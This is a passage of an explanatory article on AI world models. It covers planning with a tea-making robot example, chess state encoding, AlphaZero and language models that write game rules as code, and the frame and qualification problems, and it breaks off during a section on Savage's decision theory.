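# World models for physical tasks: modelling the whole environment or a reduced image of it

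## World models and how agents plan with them

In artificial intelligence, a world model is whatever an agent uses to predict how its environment will change, including in response to the agent's own actions. An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a chess program, a warehouse robot or a person. The idea goes back at least to 1943, when Kenneth Craik argued that an organism with a small internal model of reality can test its options mentally before it acts (recounted in *Solaris*, a 2026 paper on video models of the game Minecraft). Around 1990 the computer scientist Richard Sutton built the idea into learning programs. His Dyna architecture combined real experience, model learning, planning and acting in a single loop, according to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026).

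How good a world model can be depends a great deal on the environment. A board game has a short list of rules and a position that anyone can write down in full, but a kitchen has neither. A robot asked to make a cup of tea in an unfamiliar home kitchen has to find a kettle, water, a cup and tea, and bring them together in a workable order without scalding anyone. To choose its movements sensibly, it needs to predict their effects, and nobody has given it a description of this kitchen.

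### States, observations and actions

The state of the kitchen is everything about it now that affects what happens next, including where the kettle stands, how much water is in it, whether the socket has power, how hard the cupboard door sticks, and whether someone is coming in from the hall. An observation is what the agent's sensors pick up at one moment, and it usually contains less than the full state. For example, a closed steel kettle looks the same full or empty. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her company World Labs, relies on the same distinction. It treats state as complete in principle but never directly visible to any agent inside the world.

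An action is anything the agent can do, and designers choose how finely to divide actions. An action may be turning one joint by half a degree for a motor controller, or "fill the kettle" for a program that plans the whole task.

The transition function, usually written P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each possible next state s′, given the present state s and the action a. If a kettle holds water and its socket has power, pressing the switch almost always leads to a state in which the water is warming, and rarely to one in which a fuse has blown. This function belongs to the environment, and the agent uses a world model in its place. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of such models, formally defines a world model as a mapping from a state and an action to a probability distribution over future states, which approximates the true dynamics.

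A goal is a condition the agent should bring about, here a cup of hot tea in front of the person who asked. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn by trial and error, usually expresses the goal as a reward, a number received at each step, and looks for the behaviour with the highest expected total. A policy is a rule that picks an action based on what the agent has observed and its goal, if it has one. Keeping the goal separate from the model is useful because, as Oh (2026) points out in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, an agent that has learned how its environment responds can reuse that knowledge when the goal changes. For example, the robot can use what it has learned about kettles to make instant coffee.

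### One planning cycle

An agent plans with a model by comparing the predicted results of different actions before taking any of them. Suppose a robot's camera shows a steel kettle on its base with the lid closed. The robot can't see whether there is water inside, but based on earlier kettles it estimates a 40 per cent chance that there is enough. (All the figures in this example are invented.) It can either press the switch now, or carry the kettle to the tap, fill it, bring it back and then press the switch.

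The robot runs its model forward under each plan. A sequence of future states imagined under chosen actions is a rollout; Oh keeps the word "trajectory" for a sequence that the real environment produced. If the robot presses the switch at once, rollouts that start with water in the kettle end in boiling water, and rollouts that start with an empty kettle end with the safety cut-out. This plan therefore works in 40 per cent of rollouts. If the robot fills the kettle first, the starting level hardly matters, but every rollout includes a trip to the sink, and in some of them the kettle slips or will not fit under the tap. If 80 per cent of these rollouts succeed, and a plan's score is its chance of ending in boiling water, filling first scores twice as high as pressing the switch at once.

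The robot then carries out only the start of the winning plan. It grips the handle and lifts, and the sensors in its wrist register a heavy load. Suppose that a kettle with enough water produces a reading like this nine times in ten, and an empty kettle once in ten. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, now puts the chance of enough water at

(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 0.86.

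Setting the kettle back down and pressing the switch should work about 86 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for continuing to the sink. So the robot abandons its previous plan and switches the kettle on.

In this procedure, which engineers call model predictive control, the agent imagines several action sequences, executes the start of the best one, observes the result, and plans again. The chosen sequence is only the best of those the agent imagined, judged by its own model's predictions. An error in the model can therefore lead to a bad choice at any step, but the agent observes again before committing to the rest of the plan.

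Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer who left Meta to found a world-model company, puts this kind of search at the centre of his proposed design for intelligent machines. In his lecture slides (LeCun, 2026), a perception module represents the initial state, the world model predicts the states that would follow from a proposed sequence of actions, and the search looks for actions that meet the task objective. Separate "guardrail" objectives impose safety constraints. For the tea robot, a guardrail might heavily penalise any rollout in which boiling water passes over somebody's hand, even if that rollout makes the tea quickly.

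Model predictive control with a learned model already runs on physical robots. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video, with no record of anyone's actions. They then used under 62 hours of robot video to train a further network that predicts what follows from a given movement of the arm. It predicts latent states, which are learned lists of numbers that represent the state inside a neural network, rather than images. The team installed the system on arms in two laboratories where it had collected no training data, and the arms picked up and placed unfamiliar objects. The goals were given as images of the desired result, and the paper describes the system as planning towards sub-goals that it receives rather than works out. The system can move a cup across a table this way, but for a task such as making tea,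 someone still has to divide the task into steps and supply an image for each.

### Acting without an explicit model

An agent can act without planning if its policy maps each observation directly to an action. Course slides from Rose-Hulman (2024) describe two modes that LeCun distinguished in a 2022 paper. In Mode-1, the perception module estimates the state of the world and a policy module computes an action directly from that estimate, without using the world model or the cost (the score of a predicted outcome). In Mode-2, the system reasons using both the world model and the cost. LeCun based the two modes on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, habitual thought and slow, deliberate thought.

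A Mode-1 tea robot might have trained on thousands of recordings of people facing a kettle and lifting it. It lifts the kettle because lifting followed similar images in the recordings, and it never computes what a full or an empty kettle would do. Vision-language-action models, neural networks that map camera images and an instruction directly to robot movements, are the current form of this approach. They don't have to search through imagined futures at every step, but they also have no separate predictor that an engineer could inspect or the robot could use for a task unlike those in the recordings. Such a model may still have learned regularities in how kettles behave. Oh uses the term "implicit world model" for this kind of predictive structure, which is spread through a network that has no standalone function for the dynamics.

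*Agents Modeling the World*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, places agents on a range between two extremes. At one extreme, the model is so good that the agent can ignore its sensors. It computes each next state from the current state and the way the world changes, and decides what to do by reasoning alone. This is called dead reckoning. The tea robot could try to cross the kitchen this way by counting the turns of its wheels, but wheels slip, and no wheel has exactly the diameter in its specification. An error of one per cent puts the robot five centimetres out after five metres, which is enough for the gripper to miss the handle, and the error grows as the robot keeps moving. Poole and Mackworth allow that a model can still be useful if it is accurate at some level of detail. A route on a map helps a traveller even though it leaves out the individual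 steps.

A purely reactive agent, at the opposite extreme, acts on its current sensor readings without updating any internal record of the world. If the robot worked this way, the tea bags it had found in the cupboard would stop affecting its behaviour once it shut the door and turned to the sink.

Poole and Mackworth recommend combining prediction with sensing, as the robot did when it weighed the kettle in its hand. They also point out that the best model of the world usually depends on what the agent will do with it. They call a control problem "separable" if a designer can find the best model first and work out the best action afterwards, but most problems are not separable. A floor plan accurate to ten centimetres, for example, will get the robot to the sink but won't help it pour.

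### What researchers call a world model

So far "world model" has meant a predictor that an agent consults, but many researchers use the term for something else. *World Models* (2026), a broad survey of the field, found no universally accepted definition. LeCun has called the term a buzzword in the making, according to ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026).

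World Labs classifies the systems called world models by their output. A renderer outputs pixels for people to look at, a simulator outputs geometry and physics that other programs can compute with, and a planner outputs actions. A renderer can produce a flawless video of someone pouring tea without representing the amount of liquid in the cup. World Labs considers simulators the most consequential of the three. It has a commercial interest in that ranking because it sells Marble, a program that generates three-dimensional scenes and is at least an early form of simulator, but the classification is still useful.

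The Shanghai team accepts the classification but objects that it covers only outputs. It argues that a single internal model could feed a renderer, a simulator and a planner, and that the hard problem is how to build that model. The team distinguishes researchers who want a world model mainly for understanding, as a compact representation of what is going on, from those who want it mainly for prediction. It sides with understanding because a video generator can produce very realistic futures and still be unreliable for control if it does not represent something hidden or what an intervention would change. The survey *World Models* proposes a similar distinction between "predictive world models", which forecast future states conditioned on actions, and "generative world simulators", which produce realistic sensory data but may offer no control.

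LeCun's usage fits questions about planning. In his usage, a world model lets an agent predict the consequences of its own actions. A hand-written physics program qualifies. A video generator also qualifies if it takes the robot's action as an input and the robot uses the result to choose what to do, but not if it only makes films. A network that maps camera images directly to movements is a policy, although World Labs would class it as a planner and therefore as a world model. Whether such a network contains an implicit model is a separate question.

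The term "state" also varies in meaning. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) uses it for the agent's internal representation of its environment, as is common in work on neural networks. In the terms above, that is a latent state. The state itself is the actual condition of the kitchen, which the latent state may represent inaccurately.

### Two senses of "image of the environment"

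An agent that cannot model its whole environment may work from a "reduced image" of it, which can mean either a partial representation of the environment's current state or a simplified model of how the environment changes when the agent acts. A robot that looks at a kettle can represent where the kettle is, but it also needs a model of how the kettle moves to predict what will happen if it pushes the kettle.

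An image can be what the sensors show, such as a frame from the robot's camera. The frame shows the pattern on the tiles, the glare on the steel and a calendar on the wall, but not the water level, the back of the kettle or the contents of any closed cupboard. What it shows depends on where the camera points and what light reaches it, not on what is relevant to making tea.

An image can also be a set of variables that someone or something chose to keep. Jay Forrester, the engineer who founded system dynamics, the study of complex systems, described the mental images of managers and legislators in this way. "A mental image is a model," Forrester (1971) wrote in *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems*, a paper that grew out of testimony to a congressional subcommittee on urban growth. People represent a city or a government in their heads using only selected concepts and relationships.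 A decade earlier, in a passage that *Mental Models Concepts* reproduces, he had warned that such images are not necessarily correct. Even a good selection is not enough, in Forrester's view, because people's assumptions about how a system fits together are usually nearer the truth than their conclusions about how it will behave. He therefore wanted computers to run the models forward.

For the tea robot, a chosen image might be a short list: position of the kettle, litres of water in it, power on or off, position of the cup, and distance to the nearest person. The list omits the tiles and the calendar but includes the water level, which the robot has to infer from weight or memory because a camera image of a closed steel kettle doesn't show it. An engineer may write the list, or the contents of the image may be learned in training. Assran and colleagues trained their network to predict in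 its own learned representation so that it could focus on predictable aspects of a scene, such as the path of a moving object, and ignore unpredictable detail, such as the exact place of each blade of grass. The resulting latent state is also a chosen image, even though no person specified its contents.

A model can therefore omit part of the environment because the sensors did not capture it, or because the designer or the training process left it out. More cameras may fill a gap in the sensors' coverage, but they don't help if the model has no way to represent the missing variable.

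### Complete and partial models

A complete model holds the full state and the exact transition function. A partial model predicts only some variables, or only the results of some actions in some states. The kettle model in the planning example was partial in both respects. It covered only water, heat and a few mishaps, and it predicted only the results of lifting, filling and switching on.

According to World Labs, the field has bet since the late 1980s that a sufficiently rich model of the world is all an agent needs to act in it. The Shanghai team defines a world model as one that compresses the changes of the physical world under finite computing resources and need not reproduce that world exhaustively. The two positions are compatible, but neither provides a way to measure whether a model is sufficiently rich. They also leave open which tasks allow a complete model, how having only a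 partial model affects an agent's behaviour, and how much of the world the model can omit before the agent fails at a task such as making tea.

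## What a complete model of a game contains

A task allows a complete model if it meets five conditions. A fixed list of variables covers everything that affects what happens next. Exact rules determine the result of every action or, where chance plays a part, the probability of every result. The moves are discrete, so a player chooses from a definite set of options. The game has a defined end and a rule for who has won. Nothing outside the game can change it.

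Chess on paper meets all five, and Shannon chose it as a test problem for computers on similar grounds. He wrote in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) that the problem is sharply defined in both its moves and its goal, and that its discrete structure suits a digital machine.

A complete model requires the closed list, the exact rules and the isolation from outside. The other conditions matter less. Discrete moves and positions let a computer store the state without rounding. A textbook pendulum also obeys an exact equation, but a computer can store its angle only to a limited number of decimal places. The defined end gives a planner an outcome to score.

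A complete model of a game doesn't have to be deterministic. Two fair dice in backgammon have 36 equally likely outcomes, and a model that includes those probabilities is complete. The opponent is harder to model, because the rules of chess determine what each of Black's moves would do but not which one Black will choose. Shannon assumed that Black picks the reply that is worst for White. If the search reaches the end of the game, a plan that wins under this assumption wins against any opponent.

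### Chess in bits

Shannon's definition of a chess position has five parts. The first two are the placement of the pieces and the side to move. The third is whether the kings and rooks have moved, because castling (a joint move of king and rook) is legal only if neither has moved. The fourth is the last move, because a pawn that has just advanced two squares can be captured "en passant", as though it had advanced only one, but only on the next turn. The fifth is the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move, because a player can claim a draw when that number reaches fifty for each side.

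A square on a chessboard is either empty or holds one of six kinds of piece in one of two colours, which makes 13 possibilities. Specifying one of n possibilities takes log₂ n bits, so each square takes about 3.7 bits.

| Part of the state | Possibilities | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of 64 squares | 13⁶⁴ | 236.8 |
| Side to move | 2 | 1.0 |
| Castling rights, two for each side | 16 | 4.0 |
| En passant: one of eight columns, or none | 9 | 3.2 |
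| Fifty-move counter, 0 to 100 single moves | 101 | 6.7 |
| Total | | 251.7 |

These 252 bits don't capture the full state, because a complete model also has to store earlier positions to account for draws by repetition. Shannon ignored these draws "for simplicity". Under *Article 9* of the laws of FIDE, the international chess federation, a player can claim a draw when the same position appears for the third time, and the game ends automatically at the fifth.

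The record doesn't need every earlier move. No position from before a capture or a pawn move can return, so the record only needs the moves made since the last one. FIDE rules end the game once each side has made 75 moves without either, which limits the record to 150 single moves. Each move can be stored as a starting square and a finishing square, at six bits each, so the record adds at most 1,800 bits. The whole state of a chess game fits in less than 300 bytes, about the length of a short paragraph of English.

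The transition function is just as compact, and every probability in it is 0 or 1. If White's knight goes from g1 to f3, the model empties g1, puts a knight on f3, gives Black the move, clears any en passant right and adds one to the counter. If White's king moves for the first time, the model also clears both of White's castling rights.

Exact rules can still take a lot of computation to apply. FIDE's Laws of Chess (2022) end the game at once when neither player could checkmate by any series of legal moves. Applying this rule to a board of interlocked pawns may mean searching every possible continuation. A program that checks only the easy cases, such as king against king, lets play continue in a few blocked positions where the Laws end the game.

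Even a sharp photograph of the board shows only what is in the first row of the table. When White's king and rook stand on their home squares, the photograph is the same whether the king has never moved or has moved and returned, but White may castle only if the king has never moved. Similarly, when a white pawn on e5 stands beside a black pawn on d5, White may capture the black pawn en passant if it has just come from d7 in one move, but not if it came by way of d6. Under FIDE's repetition rule, two positions with the same pieces on the same squares therefore count as different if the available moves differ.

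So even in chess, where every piece is visible, a single observation, such as a photograph of the board, can contain less than the full state of the game. The missing information is all about earlier moves, so an agent that has watched from the start can easily work it out.

### Complete models and solved games

An agent with a complete model of a game knows what every move does but may not know which move is best. Shannon called a machine that plays legal chess "trivial" and one that plays perfect chess "quite impractical". In principle, an agent could work backward from every possible ending and label each position as won, drawn or lost. But a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a move by each side opens up roughly a thousand continuations, and forty such pairs of moves give 10¹²⁰. *An estimation method for game complexity* (2019) describes this figure, now known as Shannon's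 number, as an estimated lower bound on the size of the decision tree needed to determine the value of the opening position. Shannon wrote that at a million continuations a second, the first move would take over 10⁹⁰ years, though dividing 10¹²⁰ by that rate gives about 10¹⁰⁶ years.

A dictionary with the right move for every chess position would be smaller, but still far too big. Shannon put the number of positions at roughly 10⁴³. *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44* (Tromp, 2025) reports a better estimate, which Tromp reached in 2021. He and his collaborators built a set of 8.7 × 10⁴⁵ positions that is certain to include every legal one, drew two million at random, and checked whether each could be reached through legal moves. The error margin is under one per cent. The count for Go is exact. *The Number of Legal Go Positions* (Tromp) gives a 171-digit number, about 2.08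 × 10¹⁷⁰, which is 1.2 per cent of MathWorld's figure of 1.74 × 10¹⁷² for the ways to fill the board with black stones, white stones and gaps. Yet the rules of Go are shorter than those of chess. The number of states measures how hard a game is to solve by brute force, and has little to do with how hard its rules are to write down.

Some games are both easy to model and solved. In Nim, players take matches from piles, and Shannon describes a test for a lost position. A player writes the size of each pile in binary, one under another, and counts the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move loses against correct play. Piles of 1, 2 and 3 matches (01, 10 and 11) have two ones in each column, so the position is lost. Nobody has found such a test for chess, and Shannon doubted that one exists. He proposed looking a few moves ahead with the exact rules, then scoring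 the resulting positions with a rough formula in which a queen counts nine points and a pawn one.

The programmers of DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi in 2017 by playing against itself, also gave it the exact rules, but they replaced Shannon's rough formula with a neural network. To choose a move, AlphaZero used a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates on the most promising lines of play. Starting from the current position, it followed a line of moves through a tree of positions it had already examined. At each step it favoured moves that had scored well, that the network rated highly, or that it had seldom tried, and it used the rules to calculate the exact position after each one. When the line reached a position outside the tree, the network estimated the likely result, and AlphaZero used that estimate to update the score of every move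 along the line. After hundreds of these passes, it played the move it had tried most often.

AlphaZero's input for chess included castling rights, repetitions and the count of moves without progress, which a picture of the board would not show. It used the rules of chess to work out the position after each move, so those predictions were always correct, although its evaluation of a position could be wrong. Its successor, MuZero, searched with a learned model instead of the rules.

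### Language models that write the rules as code

AlphaZero depended on people to program each game. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind gave this job to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They supplied the rules of a game in English and records of five games of random moves, and asked for a Python program that defined the state, the legal moves, the result of each move, the odds of chance events, what each player can see, the rewards, and when the game is over. Automatic tests compared the program's predictions with every recorded step. When a test failed, the language model received the error message and tried again, with a limit of 500 calls. A planner then ran 1,000 simulations inside the finished program before each move.

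For games with no hidden information, the programs for tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and two newly invented games had no errors on 10,000 fresh transitions, and the backgammon programs were 99.93 per cent accurate. Connect Four took two calls on average and backgammon about seventeen.

The team then played its planner against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose moves directly, and reports that the planner did at least as well in nine of ten games. In Connect Four the planner won all 200 games, only three of them by forfeit, which is good evidence that searching an explicit model works better than choosing moves directly. But all 200 backgammon wins and 189 of the 200 wins in generalised chess were forfeits, in which Gemini attempted an illegal move or failed to produce a valid one in time. These forfeits show that a player with the rules in code avoids illegal moves, but they are little evidence of which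 player plans better.

A tougher comparison matched two planners of the same kind, one using the generated program and the other using the true rules. They did roughly equally well in four of the five fully visible games, but in backgammon the planner with the generated program won only about 15 games in 200. Lehrach and colleagues nevertheless describe the two as similarly good in all five. The results don't show whether the 0.07 per cent of predictions that were wrong caused the backgammon losses.

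A small error in a game model can lead to losses if it involves a rule that matters in competent play. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) tested this with a small army game in which the side with more material wins if play reaches the move limit. This tiebreak decides 2.5 per cent of random games but about half of the games between competent planners. A model that omits it can still score perfectly on an accuracy test that uses random games. Over 4,800 games, a hand-built agent equivalent to the incomplete model scored 0.404 against an opponent with the true rules, compared with 0.495 in a fair match.

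Aguilar Martín gives a formula for the expected harm:

harm = cost in play × (1 − r)ᴺ

Here r is the share of random games in which the missing rule comes up, and N is the number of games in the test. For the tiebreak, r is 0.025, so a test of five games has an 88 per cent chance of missing it, and a test of a hundred games has an 8 per cent chance. If a rule were twenty times rarer, a test of a hundred games would have an 88 per cent chance of missing it.

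More examples did not help either. The language models encoded the rules they received but never worked out the omitted one from recorded play, even when the records included it. Aguilar Martín concludes that they translate rules rather than infer them. The study is a single-author preprint about small games and one family of models, so the conclusion may not generalise. Still, it is consistent with the method's successes, which have been on games whose complete rules somebody had already written down.

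### Poker, Minecraft and real chess pieces

A model of poker can be complete even though players can't see each other's cards, because the deck is a fixed set of cards and the rules are exact. The players just don't know which state the game is in. Lehrach and colleagues illustrate this with a three-card deck of Jack, Queen and King. A player who holds the King knows that the opponent has either the Queen or the Jack, so the planner runs some of its simulations from one state and some from the other. In full-size Texas hold'em, a player with two cards faces 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 possible opposing hands before any shared cards appear, and a computer can list them all.

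When a game has hidden cards, the model also needs an inference function, which takes what a player has seen and returns hidden states consistent with it. For Leduc poker, a six-card version of poker, the generated programs predicted 99.8 per cent of test transitions and their inference functions passed every test. The inference tests check only whether a proposed hand is possible, not how likely it is. That likelihood depends on how the opponent bets, which the rules don't specify.

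In *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026) trained a much smaller language model to write game programs, and also found that hidden information made this difficult. The worst failure in the DeepMind experiments, on gin rummy, probably had another cause. Gin rummy has a complete model, but Gemini failed to write it. After 500 calls, its programs still got about a quarter of test transitions wrong, and the DeepMind team suspects that the game's elaborate scoring procedure was the reason.

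Minecraft has no defined end in the sense that chess has one. Players dig, build and fight in a world about 60 million blocks across, and they can continue for as long as they like. The world is a computer program that advances in steps of a twentieth of a second and stores every block and creature as numbers. For a single player, the program and its saved data are a complete model, apart from the player's own choices. A planner could copy the saved game, try something in the copy and see what happened. A complete model therefore does not need a defined end, although without one the planner has to get its goal from somewhere else. An agent that sees only the screen has much less information than a poker player, since it would have to guess at everything underground and over the horizon.

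A robot playing chess with wooden pieces can choose its move with the complete model, but that model leaves out the weight of a knight, the friction of its felt base and how close the gripper will pass to the queen. The robot would need a second, partial model to carry out the move.

The Laws of Chess show how much can go wrong at this stage even for people. Under the basic rules of play, a player who deliberately touches a piece must move it if possible, but "clearly accidental contact" doesn't count. Applying this rule requires a judgement about the player's intention, which can't be determined from the position of the pieces. Other articles cover displaced pieces, defective clocks, and players who castle with two hands. FIDE concedes in the preface that the Laws cannot cover every situation, and relies on the arbiter's judgement for the rest.

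The arbiter also keeps outside events from affecting the abstract game. If somebody's sleeve knocks over a rook, the Laws require the players to restore the position from before the accident. Chess is isolated from its surroundings partly because people have agreed to undo such accidents. No such rule can undo the spill when the tea robot knocks over a cup.

### The pen-and-paper criterion

*AGI Is Not Multimodal*, a 2025 essay in The Gradient by Brown University doctoral student Benjamin Spiegel, distinguishes two kinds of task by comparing housework with Othello, a board game in which players surround and flip each other's discs. Two people can play a full game of Othello with pen and paper, but they can't sweep a floor that way. Spiegel argues that Othello consists of symbols and the physical discs are only a convenience, whereas many tasks in the physical world cannot be fully represented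 by symbols.

The criterion gives the right answer for chess and Go. It also works for poker if a third person deals slips of paper and keeps the record. Minecraft passes too, although it would take an impractical amount of paper and time, because a person who followed the program's instructions by hand would be doing what the computer does. For chess with wooden pieces, the criterion correctly separates choosing the knight's move, which can be done on paper, from lifting the knight, which can't.

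The test works because a game of Othello consists only of a legal record of moves, so two people who write down moves in turn are playing Othello. The written position cannot misrepresent the real one in the way that a diagram can misrepresent a floor. A complete model is therefore possible for anything that passes the test.

Failing the test proves less than Spiegel suggests. Nobody can make rain with pen and paper, but meteorologists can calculate a useful forecast that way, given time. Similarly, even a perfect written description would not sweep the floor. Showing that no set of symbols could capture everything relevant about the floor requires a separate argument about dust, bristles and people who walk in during the sweeping. Failing the test also does not rule out a partial model that is good enough. Robot vacuum cleaners, for example, clean rooms using a map stored as numbers. Spiegel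 leaves open whether the necessary grasp of the physical world has to be an explicit model.

Passing the test doesn't guarantee that a particular agent has the complete model, either. Researchers trained a neural network on sequences of legal Othello moves and could read the state of the board from its internal activity. Many people took this as evidence that the network had learned the game, but a later analysis, also cited in The Gradient, found that it relied partly on shortcuts. One shortcut treated square B4 as empty whenever B4 had not appeared before A4 in the list of moves, though B4 is not empty in every such game.

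## Why no model of making tea is complete

Nobody can make tea with pen and paper, but that fact alone doesn't show that every model of making tea must be incomplete. The argument for incompleteness has three premises:

1. Nobody can list every condition that decides whether an action in a kitchen will work, or every change the action will cause.
2. The standard theory of rational choice assumes that the agent has such a list.
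3. The agent is part of the world it models, and smaller than that world, so it couldn't store the full state even if somebody wrote it down.

A complete model of making tea needs the full state and the exact transition function. Such a model is impossible if the list of what it must include never ends, or if the agent is too small to hold it. The premise about rational choice explains why an incomplete model matters to an agent that has to decide what to do.

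### The frame problem

In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were trying to describe actions in formal logic, so that a program could prove that a plan would work. They found that they had to write down a great deal about what actions do not do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates the difficulty with an object that someone paints and then moves. A kettle works just as well. Suppose an engineer gives the tea robot two rules:

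- After Fill(x), x is full.
- After Carry(x, p), x is at p.

The robot fills the kettle at the sink and carries it to its base. Anyone would conclude that the kettle on the base is full, but the two rules prove only that it is on the base, because neither rules out that carrying a kettle empties it. The engineer can add a rule that carrying a kettle does not change how full it is, and another that filling a kettle does not move it. Logicians call such rules frame axioms. Most actions leave most properties unchanged, and each case needs its own axiom, such as one stating that opening a drawer does not change the colour of the kettle. M actions and N properties therefore require almost M × N axioms, so a robot with 50 actions and 1,000 properties needs nearly 50,000.

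A single general rule would be better. *Circumscription As A Solution to the Frame Problem*, a 1985 abstract from McCarthy's files, states it as "Generally, things remain as they were". Classical logic cannot express this rule, because in classical logic a new fact never overturns an old conclusion. If the robot has proved that the kettle is still full, the proof stands even after the robot learns that the kettle tipped over. Logicians therefore developed non-monotonic logics, in which new information can overturn a conclusion.

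The early versions gave some strange results. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott published the best-known case in 1987, using a gun that someone loads and later fires. The same problem arises with a kettle. The robot fills the kettle, waits a minute and presses the switch, which heats a full kettle but does nothing to an empty one. A logic that keeps the number of changes as low as possible allows two histories: either the kettle stays full and then heats up, or it empties for no reason during the wait and stays cold. Each history contains one change after the filling, so counting changes gives no reason to prefer the sensible one.

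### Side effects and missing conditions

The ramification problem concerns the indirect effects of actions. If a spoon is resting in a cup, taking the cup out of the cupboard moves the spoon as well. The rule that things remain as they were would wrongly leave the spoon in the cupboard. An engineer can add a rule that a container's contents move with it, but a long spoon may catch on the shelf. Boiling a kettle also wets the underside of the cupboard above with steam, and the extra current may trip a circuit that the toaster is already using.

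The qualification problem, which McCarthy named, is the difficulty of listing every condition an action needs in order to work. His example in a 1980 paper was a rowing boat, which will get people across a river only if it has unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other. A kettle will boil water only if it contains water, the socket has power, the fuse is intact, the heating element works, the base is dry, and nobody switches the kettle off. An engineer can keep adding conditions, but never has a reason to think the list is finished. Castling in chess also has a list of conditions. The king and rook must not have moved, the squares between them must be empty, and the king must not start in check, cross an attacked square or land on one. That list is complete because the people who wrote the rules decided that nothing else would count.

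Pollock's *Perceiving and Reasoning about a Changing World* proposes solutions to all three problems based on defeasible reasoning, in which an agent holds a conclusion until it finds a reason to give it up. A robot that reasons this way can expect the kettle to boil without first checking the fuse. But it still has to recognise reasons for doubt. For example, a burnt smell will make it doubt that the kettle works only if it knows that burnt smells can mean a broken kettle.

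### Dennett's robots

The philosopher Daniel Dennett turned these problems into a story in his 1984 essay "Cognitive Wheels". A robot called R1 learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. It finds the battery on a wagon and pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knows this, but it has not worked out that moving the wagon will also move the bomb.

The designers build a second robot, R1D1, which deduces the consequences of its plans before acting. The bomb explodes just after R1D1 has proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. Their third robot, R2D1, can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but its bomb also explodes while it sits outside the room, ignoring thousands of consequences that it has found to be irrelevant.

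R2D1 fails because it has to examine each consequence before it can dismiss it. Another philosopher, Jerry Fodor, called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". Telling the robot to consider only what is relevant doesn't help, because relevance depends on the task. If the robot takes a cup from the cupboard to make tea, it matters that the cup can now hold tea, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf under the cup is now exposed. Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of artificial intelligence, saw an infinite regress, because the robot needs to know the context to pick out the relevant features but can recognise the context only by features it has already picked out as relevant.

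McDermott's answer, the "sleeping dog" strategy, was that programs can update the facts an action is known to change and leave the rest of the database alone. The robot records the cup's new position and doesn't check the spoons. This will occasionally be a mistake, but people make such mistakes too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that novice chess players regularly miss consequences they had all the information to work out. Fodor replied that human fallibility doesn't explain how to decide which facts to consider and which to skip.

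McDermott has a good answer to the worry that a robot in a kitchen would think forever. But his answer does not support the idea of a complete model, because a robot that leaves the spoon out of its reasoning has a partial model.

### What the formal solutions settle

Logicians did solve the frame problem in its original form. Raymond Reiter's solution, from the early 1990s, replaces the frame axioms with one rule for each property. For the kettle, the rule is roughly this:

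The kettle is full after an action if and only if either the action filled it or it was already full and the action did not empty it.

The rule then lists the actions that fill a kettle and those that empty it. With one such rule per property and one per action for its preconditions, the robot with 50 actions and 1,000 properties needs about 1,050 rules instead of nearly 50,000. Murray Shanahan's solution, in a 1997 book, is to assume first that the recorded events and effects are the only ones, and then to apply the rule that things stay as they were. This excludes the history in which the kettle empties by itself, because no recorded event would empty it.

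Both solutions depend on the engineer having listed every cause of change. Reiter's "if and only if" implies that nothing else can empty the kettle, which is false if the kettle leaks through a cracked seam or someone else pours from it. His precondition rules likewise assume that an unfinished list of conditions is complete. The logic then gives correct conclusions about the kitchen the engineer described, but the real kitchen may differ.

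The solutions also depend on a sensible choice of properties. Fodor illustrated this by inventing the "fridgeon", which is any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Turning off the fridge therefore changes every particle in the universe. Shanahan showed that logic can represent this change concisely. But most things stay the same only when the properties are well chosen, and the logic doesn't determine which properties to use.

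Today's robots mostly learn their models from data and contain no axioms, so the researchers who build them don't encounter the frame problem in McCarthy and Hayes's form. But the learned models still omit conditions that are too rare to appear in the training data. Suppose that 200 different faults can stop a kettle from boiling, and that each occurs once in 5,000 attempts (these figures are invented). By the formula that Aguilar Martín used for missing game rules, a robot trained on 1,000 attempts has an 82 per cent chance of never having seen any particular fault. About 164 of the 200 will be missing from its training data, and roughly one later attempt in thirty will involve one of them.

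A probabilistic model can represent all 200 faults with a single figure, such as a 4 per cent chance that pressing the switch fails. That figure may be right on average across many kitchens but wrong in each one. If the circuit breaker has tripped, the switch will fail every time, but a model that treats each press as independent still gives a second press a 96 per cent chance of working. An exact transition function would take the circuit breaker into account.

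### Savage's small worlds

In the planning example, the robot chooses between pressing the switch and filling the kettle first. The statistician Leonard Savage described this kind of choice in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). An agent has a list of possible states and a list of acts, and each act leads to a known consequence in each state. Savage proved that if the agent's preferences obey certain rules, it chooses as though it had assigned a probability to every state and a value to every consequence and picked the act with the highest expected value.

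In Savage's own example, someone making an omelette has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten.

| Act | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette, saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelette |

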